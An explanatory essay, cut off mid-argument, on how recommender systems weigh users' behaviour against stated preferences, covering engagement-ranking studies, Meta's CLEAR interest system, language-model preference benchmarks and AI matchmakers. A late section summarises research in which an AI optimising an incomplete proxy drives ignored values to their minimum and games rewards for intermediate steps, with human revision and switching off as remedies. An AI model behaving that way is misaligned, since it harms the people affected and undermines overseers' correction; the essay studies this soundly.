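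The researchers wanted to interview people whose behaviour differed from their stated interests, so they left out four people who showed no gap. Another 34 did show one, but this doesn't mean that nearly everyone has a serious gap, because half of the eight posts in the feed were low-quality and a single reaction to one of them seems to have been enough to count.

Participants mostly blamed the platforms. They argued that controversial posts attract reactions, that platforms earn money from attention, and that the most opinionated users react most and so have the most influence on the ranking. One had liked a single conspiracy post and was then shown many more. This may well explain why real feeds contain so many posts that people don't want, but it doesn't explain why participants reacted to such posts in the study, where the researchers chose the posts and no algorithm adjusted the selection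 in response to anyone's reactions.

In the interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts for an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. They put trustworthy sources near the top and kept a mix of political views. Most were happier with the result than with a feed that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook. But it is easier to choose worthy posts for someone else than for oneself, so this is better evidence of what people think a feed should contain than of what they would read.

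Four participants produced something close to the engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. They could have sincerely stated the rule "reliable sources first", but they would have needed someone else to rate the sources.

### Predicting one's own film ratings

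People did much better when they predicted their reaction to a particular film. *You Know What You Will Like* uses a question from the MovieLens homepage. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site showed members a film and asked those who hadn't seen it how they expected to rate it, from half a star to five stars.

Members made 26,020 guesses. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers left out ratings made sooner because most of those came within half an hour, too soon to have watched the film.

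The researchers compared members' guesses with four kinds of machine prediction. The first was MovieLens's own predicted rating. The second came from matrix factorization, which learns a list of numbers for each member and each film and predicts a high rating when the two lists fit well. The third came from an item-neighbourhood model, which used the member's ratings of similar films. The fourth came from a model that combined these three predictions with facts about the film and the member. The researchers trained their models on up to 33 million ratings and updated them with every rating the member had given before making the guess.

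| Prediction | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member's own guess** | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| **Combined model** | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| **Item neighbourhood** | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| **Matrix factorization** | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| **MovieLens** | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| **Film's average rating** | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

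The members' guesses were clearly the most accurate, but in the last column their lead over the three models that the researchers built could be due to chance. That column covers only the 77 members who gave different ratings to at least two films. Ordering films is a recommender's main task, and a well-built one may not be much worse at it than its users.

The guesses also contained information that the programs lacked, and adding them to the combined model reduced its average squared error by 26%. A member might, for example, have disliked the trailer or heard about the film from a friend with similar taste. But a member's earlier guesses about other films produced no detectable improvement. This is a problem for written rules, which are supposed to apply to films that nobody has asked about.

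Members later rated only 2.1% of the films they had made guesses about. The selection wasn't random, since they rated 10.2% of the films they expected to give five stars but 0.6% of those they expected to give one. The members still did better when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating.

People may also rate a film to match what they had predicted. The researchers checked this with 238 guesses about films that members had rated at least a month earlier and then reported not having seen, presumably because they had forgotten them. These guesses couldn't have influenced the ratings, which came first, yet the correlation between the two was still 0.67. The programs did at least as well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. The films were older and more popular, and the members had rated far more films, so the programs had more data to learn from.

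MovieLens members are also enthusiasts, and even they left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered. A star rating is itself a considered statement, so the study shows that people can predict what they will think of a film after watching it. They may still watch something else when they are tired.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model that treats each user as two selves, an impulsive one that reacts to the latest post and a reflective one that plans ahead. They count only the reflective self's benefit as the user's benefit.

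Each post is worth v on average to the reflective self, until that self has had enough. To read a post, the user gives up W, the value of what they could have done instead. After each post, the reflective self wants another with probability q. With probability p, the post appeals to the impulsive self, and the user automatically goes on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

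The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. The impulsive self then adds another p/(1 − p) posts, which bring no benefit and cost W each. This gives two formulas:

average number of posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose a post is worth 3, the user's time is worth 1 per post, and q is 0.8. The reflective self wants five posts and gains 2 from each, for a total of 10. If the company that runs the feed makes its posts more moreish without making them any better, this happens:

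| Moreishness (p) | Average number of posts | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 5 | 10 |
| **0.5** | 6 | 9 |
| **0.8** | 9 | 6 |
| **0.9** | 14 | 1 |
| **0.92** | 0 | 0 |

At 0.92, a visit would leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the reflective self decides not to open the app. A company that tracked only the number of posts would think it was doing better until the user quit.

The platform couldn't have avoided this by monitoring engagement more closely. If it had removed all the moreishness and made posts hold the reflective self's interest for longer, with q at 8/9, the user would have read nine posts and gained 18. In the table's case with a moreishness of 0.8, the user also reads nine posts but gains only 6. A survey could tell these cases apart by asking users how many posts they had meant to read. They would answer nine in the better case and five in the worse one.

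Engagement can be a misleading guide to what people value even when they aren't acting on impulse. Someone may watch ten mediocre instructional videos when one good one would have been enough. But engagement is a reasonable guide when no posts are very moreish and all are about equally valuable, a case Kleinberg and colleagues compare to refilling a bowl of salad. Moreish content isn't always bad either, since a gripping article may also be a better one.

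The company in the model wants its users to benefit, so the problem doesn't depend on greed or advertising. But the model defines benefit as what the reflective self wants. It also isn't based on data, so it shows how more scrolling could mean less benefit, but not how often this happens.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' answers

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

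Overall, readers wanted the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. But for political tweets, they wanted the engagement ranking's choices less, by 0.18. Those political tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 of a standard deviation. The engagement ranking selected more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, and its tweets left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

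Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by the users' answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more, and the new feed showed the ten highest-scoring of the 20 or so tweets. Its tweets were happier, less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than those in the engagement ranking.

This had a drawback, because the feed became less partisan almost entirely by showing fewer tweets from the other side. It became less hostile mainly by showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. A Democrat would have seen fewer tweets from Republicans and fewer insults to Democrats, but about as many insults to Republicans.

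The young adults who arranged feeds for imaginary users kept content from both political sides, perhaps partly because they were looking at the whole feed, whereas Milli's participants judged one tweet at a time. A person can answer "no" to every tweet from the other party and still want a balanced feed, but the scoring rule doesn't account for that wish.

When tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues gave priority to those that didn't attack the other side. This greatly reduced the hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The designers added this rule themselves, so the feed no longer followed only the users' preferences. There is some evidence that users don't mind such rules. Northwestern University (2026) reports a two-month test in which a feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed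 the platform as much as before.

The simulated feed drew on only about 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from the other side that users were happy to see. Nobody used the new feed, so the simulation doesn't show whether people would have enjoyed it or stopped opening the app.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

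In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles, and which ones they were inclined to read now or save for later. From these reactions to 42 of the articles, a program learned to predict the "actual" and "ideal" answers for the other ten.

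The researchers then recruited another 6,488 people, who reacted to the 42 articles. The program recommended one of the other ten articles to each person, either the one they would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or one at random. The table covers only the 2,504 participants for whom the actual and ideal choices differed, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

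| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the recommended article** | 52% | 40% |
| **Enjoyed reading it** | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| **Felt better off after reading it** | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| **Felt their time was well spent** | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| **Would use the service again** | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay 19% more for the service. All participants had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the lower ratings for time well spent can't simply reflect the kind of people who click on gossip.

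The results support the idea of two selves fairly well, because people enjoyed one kind of article more and felt better off after the other. But the program's ideal choices included personal finance tips, while its actual choices included a paternity scandal, so some participants may have reported that the tips made them better off because that sounded more respectable. Participants also read only one article and didn't have to pay for anything.

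The experiment also tests behaviour against statements less directly than it first appears to. Khambatta and colleagues measured "actual" preferences by asking about them, so both kinds of recommendation were designed to match what people said. People seem able to report their temptations as well as their ideals, at least when a researcher asks about each separately.

### Which to follow

People who would trust behaviour can argue that reading an article is stronger evidence of interest than ticking "science", because reading takes time. Behaviour also covers everyone, including those who never answer a prompt. Omar may be interested in crime but have forgotten to mention it or not liked to admit it, and it would be patronising to hide crime stories from him because of a form he filled in months ago. On the whole, Twitter's users slightly preferred what the engagement ranking chose for them.

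But a feed partly creates the behaviour it learns from. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people engage more and moved their political opinions to the right. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. If Omar's feed has changed what he clicks on, his clicks are weak evidence that the feed suits him.

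People often reply to a post on X because it makes them angry, and X's ranking treats the reply as interest. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts in 715 users' X feeds with the values those users said they held. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that fitted them, according to Stanford University's account of the study, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

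But this argument applies to some kinds of behaviour more than others. Posts from the accounts people followed did reflect their stated values, according to a passage from the study quoted by 404 Media. Following an account is also behaviour, but it is usually more deliberate than an angry reply. A designer who trusts behaviour could give more weight to follows and saved articles than to replies and time spent on a post.

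The argument for trusting users' considered statements is that users know best which of their own habits they regret. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a user who reads 14 posts and gains almost nothing would look like the feed's greatest success if nobody asked the user about the experience. The MovieLens members' accurate guesses show that people's answers can contain knowledge, and Khambatta's participants felt better off when the recommendations followed their ideals.

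Replacing behaviour with stated preferences has drawbacks. The same participants enjoyed their articles less, and Milli's users would have heard less from their opponents. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) also argues against the replacement because people have limited self-knowledge. Even answers that people endorse can be hard to turn into a ranking. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants approved the extra preferences that interviews drew out, but didn't prefer the resulting feeds.

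These objections are weaker for questions about particular films or articles. But nobody can answer a question about every article, so a designer who relies on stated interests has to use general rules most of the time.

Combining stated interests with behaviour looks attractive, and *Human bias in algorithm design* recommends it. The two have different errors, so each can correct some of the other's, as the members' guesses did for the combined film model. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tried a simple version on social media, taking posts that the engagement ranking had selected and reordering them by values that users had weighted in a survey. This keeps the topics that usually interest users, but it can't add posts that the engagement ranking missed.

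A formula that combines engagement with stated interests still has to settle conflicts between them. Suppose a celebrity quarrel scores 0.9 for Omar's likely engagement and 0.2 for his stated interest, while a science report scores 0.4 and 0.8. With equal weights, the report ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. If engagement gets 60% of the weight, the quarrel ranks higher, by 0.62 to 0.56. A company that earns its money from attention has an obvious reason to prefer the second formula, and it could still truthfully tell Omar that it had taken his interests into account.

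Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using occasional surveys to decide how far to trust engagement. If changes that lengthen people's sessions also lower their reported satisfaction, the company should give engagement less weight. This is better than picking a weight of 50% or 60% by instinct, but it means trusting the survey over engagement when the two disagree.

Khambatta and colleagues' program used the answers of 898 people to define a good recommendation, and used reactions to other articles to predict how thousands of other people would have answered. A news app could learn from Omar's clicks in this way without assuming that more clicks are better. This seems the most promising way to combine people's answers with their behaviour, because it needs few answers and doesn't treat engagement as the goal.

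The results of asking people what they want depend heavily on who answers. Khambatta's participants were paid to take part, whereas MovieLens users answered only about one prompt in 80. If the people who answer a news app's questions are unusually conscientious, the program may learn their ideals and apply them to everyone else.

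## Preferences written in plain language

When Omar joined the news app, he filled in a form that listed subjects such as politics and science, so he could ask only for things its designers had thought of. Suppose the app now has a text box, and he types "less celebrity news, more about my town". A language model can interpret this even if nobody planned for it. But the app still has to find and rank stories, so it must turn his request into searches, scores and exclusions before the request can affect what he sees.

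### Interpreting and storing a request

Omar's request is ambiguous. "Less" could mean half as much or none at all. "My town" could be where he lives or where he grew up, and "celebrity news" may or may not include a footballer's divorce. If a famous actor opens a library in his town, the story fits both halves of the request. The designer of a weighted sum would have to settle that case by choosing two weights. A language model will settle it even if neither Omar nor the designer has thought about it, so the app should show Omar the model's interpretation before acting on it.

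On Instagram and Facebook, Meta handles requests written in plain language. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, parts of which have been running for more than a year. On Instagram's "Your Algorithm" page, users can read and edit a list of their interests in ordinary words.

A language model drafts the list from a summary of the user's recent activity. Another program then looks through the user's history for events that support each interest, such as watching a related video, and drops interests with fewer than three. When a user types a request, the system reduces it to a standard label and adds it to the same record. If Omar lived in Leeds and used Instagram, part of his record might look like this:

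| Interest | Source | Supporting events | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Football** | Inferred | 31 | Active, but may expire if he stops watching |
| **Celebrity news** | Inferred, then edited by Omar | 14 | Suppressed until he changes it |
| **Leeds news** | Typed by Omar | 0 | Added until he changes it |

Typed and inferred interests have the same format, so the programs that search for and rank videos can use both. A typed interest doesn't need three supporting events, so people can ask for something they have never watched.

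Guo and colleagues give requests for less of something the same label as requests to remove it, so the difference between "less celebrity news" and "no celebrity news" may disappear in the label.

### Why typed requests outrank inferences

The language model keeps updating the list as new activity comes in. If Omar watched a few celebrity videos after typing his request, a system that followed the latest inference would put celebrity news back. CLEAR prevents this by storing typed requests separately and giving them precedence over inferences.

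Meta's own review of the lists supports this choice. When 393 users rated 7,261 of the displayed interests, they called about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had watched without being interested, and another 29% were passing interests. Users can quickly tell these from their lasting interests, which is hard to do from a record of what they watched.

The lists are more accurate than complete. In a separate test, Guo and colleagues compared inferred interests with a fuller profile written by a language model. Requiring three supporting events instead of none raised the share of listed interests that matched the profile from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of the profile's interests that the list covered from 46.2% to 28.7%. The page also shows only some of the interests the system uses, and the ranking model has other information about users that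 the page never shows. Omar can correct the mistakes he sees, but others may affect his feed without his knowledge.

### Finding and ranking the videos

Omar's feed can't show him news from Leeds if there is none among the videos it ranks, so CLEAR searches for more, using the label and related phrases, such as "Leeds council". It also turns the label into a list of numbers and looks for videos with similar numbers, which could find a clip about a Leeds suburb that never mentions the city. Once Omar has watched some local videos, CLEAR can look for others that appealed to the same viewers. A fourth method uses a generative model to suggest candidates. Another program then discards anything off topic.

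The remaining videos have to compete with football clips, which Omar has a long history of watching. CLEAR temporarily raises the scores of videos that match a new request and can reserve a few top positions for them. To keep Leeds news from taking over the feed, CLEAR tracks how much of it Omar has recently seen and promotes it less as that amount grows.

Guo and colleagues report that the average user got a matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they typed them. A separate AI model rated 87.2% of the matches as on topic. On a test set of 137 pairs of videos and interests, ratings from versions of this model agreed with human ratings 93% to 98% of the time.

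Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In an experiment with randomly assigned users, Meta switched off the special treatment of typed interests one part at a time. Switching off all of it lowered the share of new interests that got a video the same day by 33.5 percentage points. The extra searches accounted for 13.7 points, the reserved positions for 11.1 and the higher scores for 8.7. Subtracting 33.5 from 79.6 suggests that roughly 46% of new interests would have got a video without special treatment, perhaps because many people ask for things they already watch. The estimate is rough because the experiment counted matches a little more strictly.

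One video is also a low standard for "more about my town". A better measure is how much of the feed changes. For 82.6% of users with a typed interest, matching videos made up at least 5% of recommendations, or one video in 20. That is enough to notice but would disappoint someone who wanted a mostly local feed.

Users pressed "like" on 11.55% of the matching local videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped a slightly higher share within three seconds and spent 10% less time on each. A ranking based on viewing time would therefore tend to show fewer of these videos, while one based on likes would tend to show more. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the lower viewing time may only reflect shorter clips.

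### Removing an interest

When Omar suppresses celebrity news, CLEAR takes it off his list and filters matching videos out of his feed. The filter can miss videos that fall under a related label. For example, a tour of an actor's new kitchen might count as home design.

Meta tested an additional step that moves similar videos down the ranking. Compared with the filter alone, it made suppressed interests 11.8% less likely to reappear on the same day and 24% less likely at 28 days. These are relative reductions, so if 50 of every 100 suppressed interests had been reappearing at 28 days, 38 still would. Removing an interest therefore works more like a strong preference than a cut-off. That suits Omar, who asked for less, but it could upset someone who has suppressed videos about dieting because of an eating disorder.

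### When an instruction goes stale

An inferred interest can expire when the user stops watching related videos, but a typed request stays in effect until the user changes it. If Omar types "Leeds news" and later moves from Leeds to Bristol, he will probably notice the outdated request because his feed will keep showing him stories about Leeds.

An outdated request to remove a topic is harder to notice. Suppose Omar types "no football" in the week his team is relegated and has forgotten about it by the next season. He sees little football, so nothing reminds him of the request. If he comes across a football clip and watches it to the end, the system can't determine whether he has changed his mind or given in to a habit he was trying to break. Cancelling his request because he watched the clip would defeat the purpose of giving requests precedence over viewing behavior.

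Giving every request an expiry date would be a crude solution, and one of Meta's experiments suggests that age is a poor guide to whether a request is stale. CLEAR used to stop searching for videos on a typed interest once the interest reached a certain age. The replacement drops the age limit, searches for older interests only if their recent views pass a threshold, and favours those the user has seen least recently. This raised by 8.34% the share of active interests for which people watched a matching video for at least three seconds, so many old requests were apparently still welcome. The threshold also means that if Omar ignored the Leeds videos, the system could stop looking for new ones even though the interest stayed on his list.

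No such evidence builds up for removals, because people can't ignore videos they don't see. It would be better to show the date beside each removal and ask people every few months whether it still applies. People can also put a time limit in the request, such as "no football until August". A language model can interpret this, but the limit will have no effect unless the record has a date field.

### Values and surface features

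An assistant that has seen someone's choices but hasn't been told what they want has to guess the reason for those choices, and several reasons may fit. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, even if it means a longer wait for an appointment. By coincidence, all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that mistakes this coincidence for the patient's preference will recommend family doctors, even those who explain nothing, when it should recommend doctors of any specialty who explain things well.

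To test whether language models follow a value or a surface feature when predicting a user's choices, the researchers first paired the two and then separated them. For example, they might show a model a user who repeatedly chose AI tools that avoid harm and use formal language over tools that promote justice and use informal language. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that promotes justice but uses formal language. If it predicted the harm-avoiding tool, it had followed the value rather than the style.

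The researchers tested nine models on 12,000 such questions, each after 5, 20 or 40 example choices. On average the models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, apparently because they kept mentioning the surface features in their reasoning. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

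The models' predictions may have been reasonable, because the examples fit both explanations equally well, and someone who has chosen a formal tool 40 times may well like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. The 30% shows that the models relied mainly on surface features, but we don't know whether people would have followed the value more often in the same test, because the study used human participants only to check the materials.

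The result may also be out of date, because the models tested were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, all from 2024 or early 2025. Models have changed a great deal since then, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. Newer models won't necessarily do better, since larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones from the same family.

The models were good at telling which option reflected which value when the researchers named the values, but had difficulty working out the value from the choices. The patient could avoid most of this difficulty by writing "I want doctors who take time to explain things, whatever their specialty". For people who wouldn't think to write this, *VISTA* (2026) proposes asking a few survey questions about their values and adjusting the model's internal calculations to fit the answers. The model then doesn't have to infer values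 from choices, but the patient can't read or correct the adjustment as they could a sentence.

AI developers also write down values for their assistants, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude. A principle such as "be helpful, honest and harmless" applies to requests that nobody foresaw, whereas a formula covers only the attributes its designer included. But a formula always gives the same result for the same numbers, while two readers may apply the same principle differently. If someone asks how much of a painkiller is dangerous, one reader may think that answering prevents harm and another that it risks causing it. A language model's own tendencies also affect how it applies a written principle. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found it harder to steer models towards values that conflict with their prosocial defaults, such as self-enhancement.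 A user who writes "put my career first" may therefore get more advice about considering others than they asked for.

### Preferences that appear during the search

Sometimes people can't write a preference down because they don't have it yet. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of AI shopping and travel assistants, gives the example of a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes but wants them as soon as the assistant mentions a shoe with one. Asking "what features do you want?" at the start wouldn't have revealed this preference.

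The test includes three other kinds of preference. Some are firm but unstated, like a shoe size the user gives only when asked. Some are flexible, and others are impossible to meet, such as a colour that is out of stock, so the assistant has to find out what the user would accept instead. Each of the 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks mixes several kinds. Another language model simulates the user, with instructions about when to reveal each preference.

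Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models overall. This table shows how well it satisfied each kind of preference in the tasks it completed, where 1 is perfect:

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm but unstated** | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| **Flexible** | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| **Impossible to meet as first stated** | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| **Prompted by a product or booking option** | 0.23 | 0.65 |

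The scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an assistant gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. No model satisfied every preference in more than 29% of the shopping tasks or 21% of the travel tasks.

The low score for prompted preferences in shopping is less certain than it looks, because the 100 tasks contained only about 35 of them. In travel, the models did about as well on prompted preferences as on the impossible ones. A likely reason for the difference is the number of options. A traveller has about 14 for each booking, so an assistant that describes a few flights will probably mention the detail that matters. This is less likely in shopping, where the catalogue has 1.2 million products.

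The assistants also wrote very little to their users. In at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the user no messages. The researchers tried prompting the models to state before each step whether they were unsure about a preference, but this didn't reliably help. Llama 3.1 then asked so many questions in the travel tasks that it finished only 23% of them, down from 96%.

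Real shoppers may be easier to help than the simulated ones, who revealed a prompted preference only if the assistant mentioned exactly the right feature. A real runner might ask why one shoe costs so much more than another. The five models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may do better. A more lasting problem is that the test counts every prompted preference as a real one. The shop earns more when a runner hears about carbon plates and decides they want them, whether the runner has discovered something useful or fallen for a sales pitch.

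Critiquing examples can also lead users to form preferences they didn't have at the start. A language model lets users object to an example in their own words, but someone still has to choose which examples to show.

### Matchmakers that interview their clients

Early computer matchmakers gave clients a form and no way to explain their answers. Some dating services now use an AI interviewer instead. One of them, Known, launched in San Francisco in February 2026, according to KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*. It asks new users about their work, past relationships, religious views and ideal partner. The Star's *You don't need to swipe right. AI is transforming dating apps* (2025) reports that Known's founders wrote the questions with a group of psychologists. According to Song's *AI Dating App* (2026), the program also analyses users' hesitations, intonation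 and laughter. The app proposes one person at a time, with no profiles to browse, and charges $15 to arrange a date.

Unlike a tick box, an interviewer can ask what someone means by "religious", and can ask about recent events instead of general traits. A reporter for Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026) phoned Joey, another AI matchmaker, which asked what time she had woken up that day and how often she had talked with her family that week. Most people can answer such questions without analysing their own personality. But Joey's software, like FirstDate's, still has to infer from the answers what kind of partner someone wants.

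The companies' figures mostly measure whether people agree to meet. TechCrunch's *Known uses voice AI to help you go on more in-person dates* reported in December 2025 that 80% of introductions in a San Francisco test had led to dates. Known later claimed, according to DatingNews, that its users accepted 50% of proposed dates, compared with an average of one in 30 elsewhere.

Even if these figures are accurate, they are weak evidence of the quality of the matches. People willing to talk to a machine for half an hour are probably keener to go on a date than people flicking through profiles. They also see one proposed match at a time, which makes each harder to dismiss. As with Operation Match, only a comparison with random pairs could show whether the questions help, and neither figure comes from such a comparison.

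Song describes a San Diego user, Erica Solberg, who had a lot in common with her first match but didn't see him again. She talked to the second for four hours and went on another date with him. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes Marie Lansley, who received a match with a written summary of why they might be compatible. She turned him down because he wasn't her type and she didn't want to pay the $15.

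A language model could write a summary like Lansley's, with plausible reasons for a match, for almost any two people. Unless the program used those reasons to choose the match, she can learn no more about the rule from them than Operation Match's clients could from the length of its questionnaire. The summary may also raise expectations, as OkCupid's false percentages did. Bumble plans to send similar summaries through Bee, an assistant that interviews users by text or voice, according to The Next Web (2026). By the company's second-quarter earnings call, only selected members had access to Bee. Bumble said Bee was producing more relevant matches, a claim that AlphaSense's *Bumble Inc Earnings* reports without a figure.

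Researchers have started to test whether language models can predict compatibility, mostly using records of past speed dates. In *Love First, Know Later* (2025), two models play the people on a date, each working from a written description, and a third rates the couple from 0 to 10. *Cognibit* (2026) quotes an accuracy of 77.8% for a similar program, CogniPair, on a data set of 8,378 speed-dating encounters. Whether that is good depends on how often people matched. If one date in six ends in a match, a program that always predicts "no match" is right 83% of the time. Cognibit's simpler scoring formula became three percentage points more accurate when its designers stopped scoring couples higher for having similar personalities, which is some evidence against the rule that paired the Univac couple.

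Language models have done better when they could read what two people said to each other. Digital Watch's *Researchers find AI matches human judgement in dating* describes a study of conversations from 964 speed dates, in which models were about as good as human judges at predicting whether the pair would exchange contact details. Known and Bee interview people separately, before they meet, so their position is closer to that of Joel and colleagues, who had only questionnaires and couldn't predict who would particularly like whom. Half an hour of speech contains information that a questionnaire misses, but nobody has yet shown that it helps predict who will like whom.

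## Limits to formalising values

Some problems with written preferences would remain even if everyone answered honestly and programs recorded every answer correctly. A formula can leave out something that matters. Two options may have no ranking for a program to discover. The same behaviour can come from opposite goals, and a group can lack a consistent ranking even when each member has one.

### What the formula leaves out

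Omar's news app has ten places a day to divide between entertainment stories and local ones. He values both, but each extra story of one kind adds less than the one before. If he gets x entertainment stories and y local ones, the page is worth this much to him:

value = √x + √y

The designers forgot about local news, so their formula counts only x.

| Entertainment stories (x) | Local stories (y) | Formula's score | Value to Omar |
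|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| **2** | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| **5** | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| **8** | 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| **10** | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

The formula picks ten entertainment stories, the worst page in the table for Omar. But when a page has fewer than five, adding another raises both its score and its value to him. Designers who tested the formula on small changes to such a page would conclude that it worked.

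This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down once the authorities relied on them for control. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when aiming at an incomplete measure is certain to do harm.

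"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who wants more of several attributes, when limited resources force trade-offs between them. A robot maximises a score that rewards more of some attributes and ignores the rest. If the robot settles on a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the score by reducing an ignored attribute slightly and using the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

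That outcome might still be tolerable, but the stronger theorem adds two conditions under which it isn't. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level must be compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Second, an ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however it maximises the score. The first condition tends to hold when further increases in each attribute become less valuable or harder to achieve as the attribute grows.

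Omar's page shows the simpler result but not the unlimited loss, because the number of local stories can't fall below zero and the page is never worth less than 3.16. A user's health or a town's trust in its newspaper can fall much further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a feed whose value is the sum of its advertising revenue, the quality of people's interactions, its variety and the health of its community. The squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The best feed has 5 of each, giving a value of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and interactions ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, giving a value of about 14. If the feed started with plenty of variety and a healthy community, its value first rises and then falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two attributes the system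 maximises.

A formula can also fail because it rewards a step towards the goal as well as the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward of this kind can have severe effects. For example, a dating site might get 100 points when a couple leaves together and 1 point for each day they spend messaging. If finding another suitable pair takes 200 days, the site scores more by keeping a couple messaging, which earns one point a day, than by letting couples leave, which earns about half a point a day.

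Few recommenders can change the options they choose from. A hotel recommender whose formula leaves out quiet may overlook quiet hotels, but it can't make hotels noisier. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises single formulas in general but accepts them for narrow tasks such as planning a trip. In these tasks, people are usually willing to trade one value against another, and a mistake by a system with limited powers has limited effects. This is a good defence of using a formula on a small site, but a weaker one for a site that handles most of a city's bookings. If that site's formula rewards pools and ignores quiet, hotel owners have a reason to build pools and save on soundproofing.

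One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest is to make the robot leave the ignored attributes as they are. If Omar's page had two entertainment stories, five local ones and three empty places, the app could fill the empty places with entertainment but could not replace any local stories. This would raise the page's value from 3.65 to 4.47. However, the robot would have to recognise the attributes nobody mentioned.

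The other remedy is for the person to keep revising the formula so that it always counts whatever would currently help most for the resources it uses. With two entertainment stories and eight local ones, adding an entertainment story adds 0.32 and removing a local story subtracts 0.18, so the formula should count entertainment. At five of each, no swap helps, and the person should stop the app. This works if the app wastes no resources, changes things slowly enough for the person to react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions. If it may waste resources, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome.

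The person in the model knows what every attribute is worth and only has trouble combining them into one formula. But designers who have never thought about local news won't notice it disappearing from the recommendations until somebody complains.

### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

A utility function can represent someone's ranking of a finite list of options if and only if the ranking is transitive and complete. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C, which rules out circular preferences. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other.

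Completeness looks harmless, because two options would seem to be equally good if neither is better. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a counterexample, a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lays out the reasoning, known as the small-improvement argument:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
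2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the same career without it.
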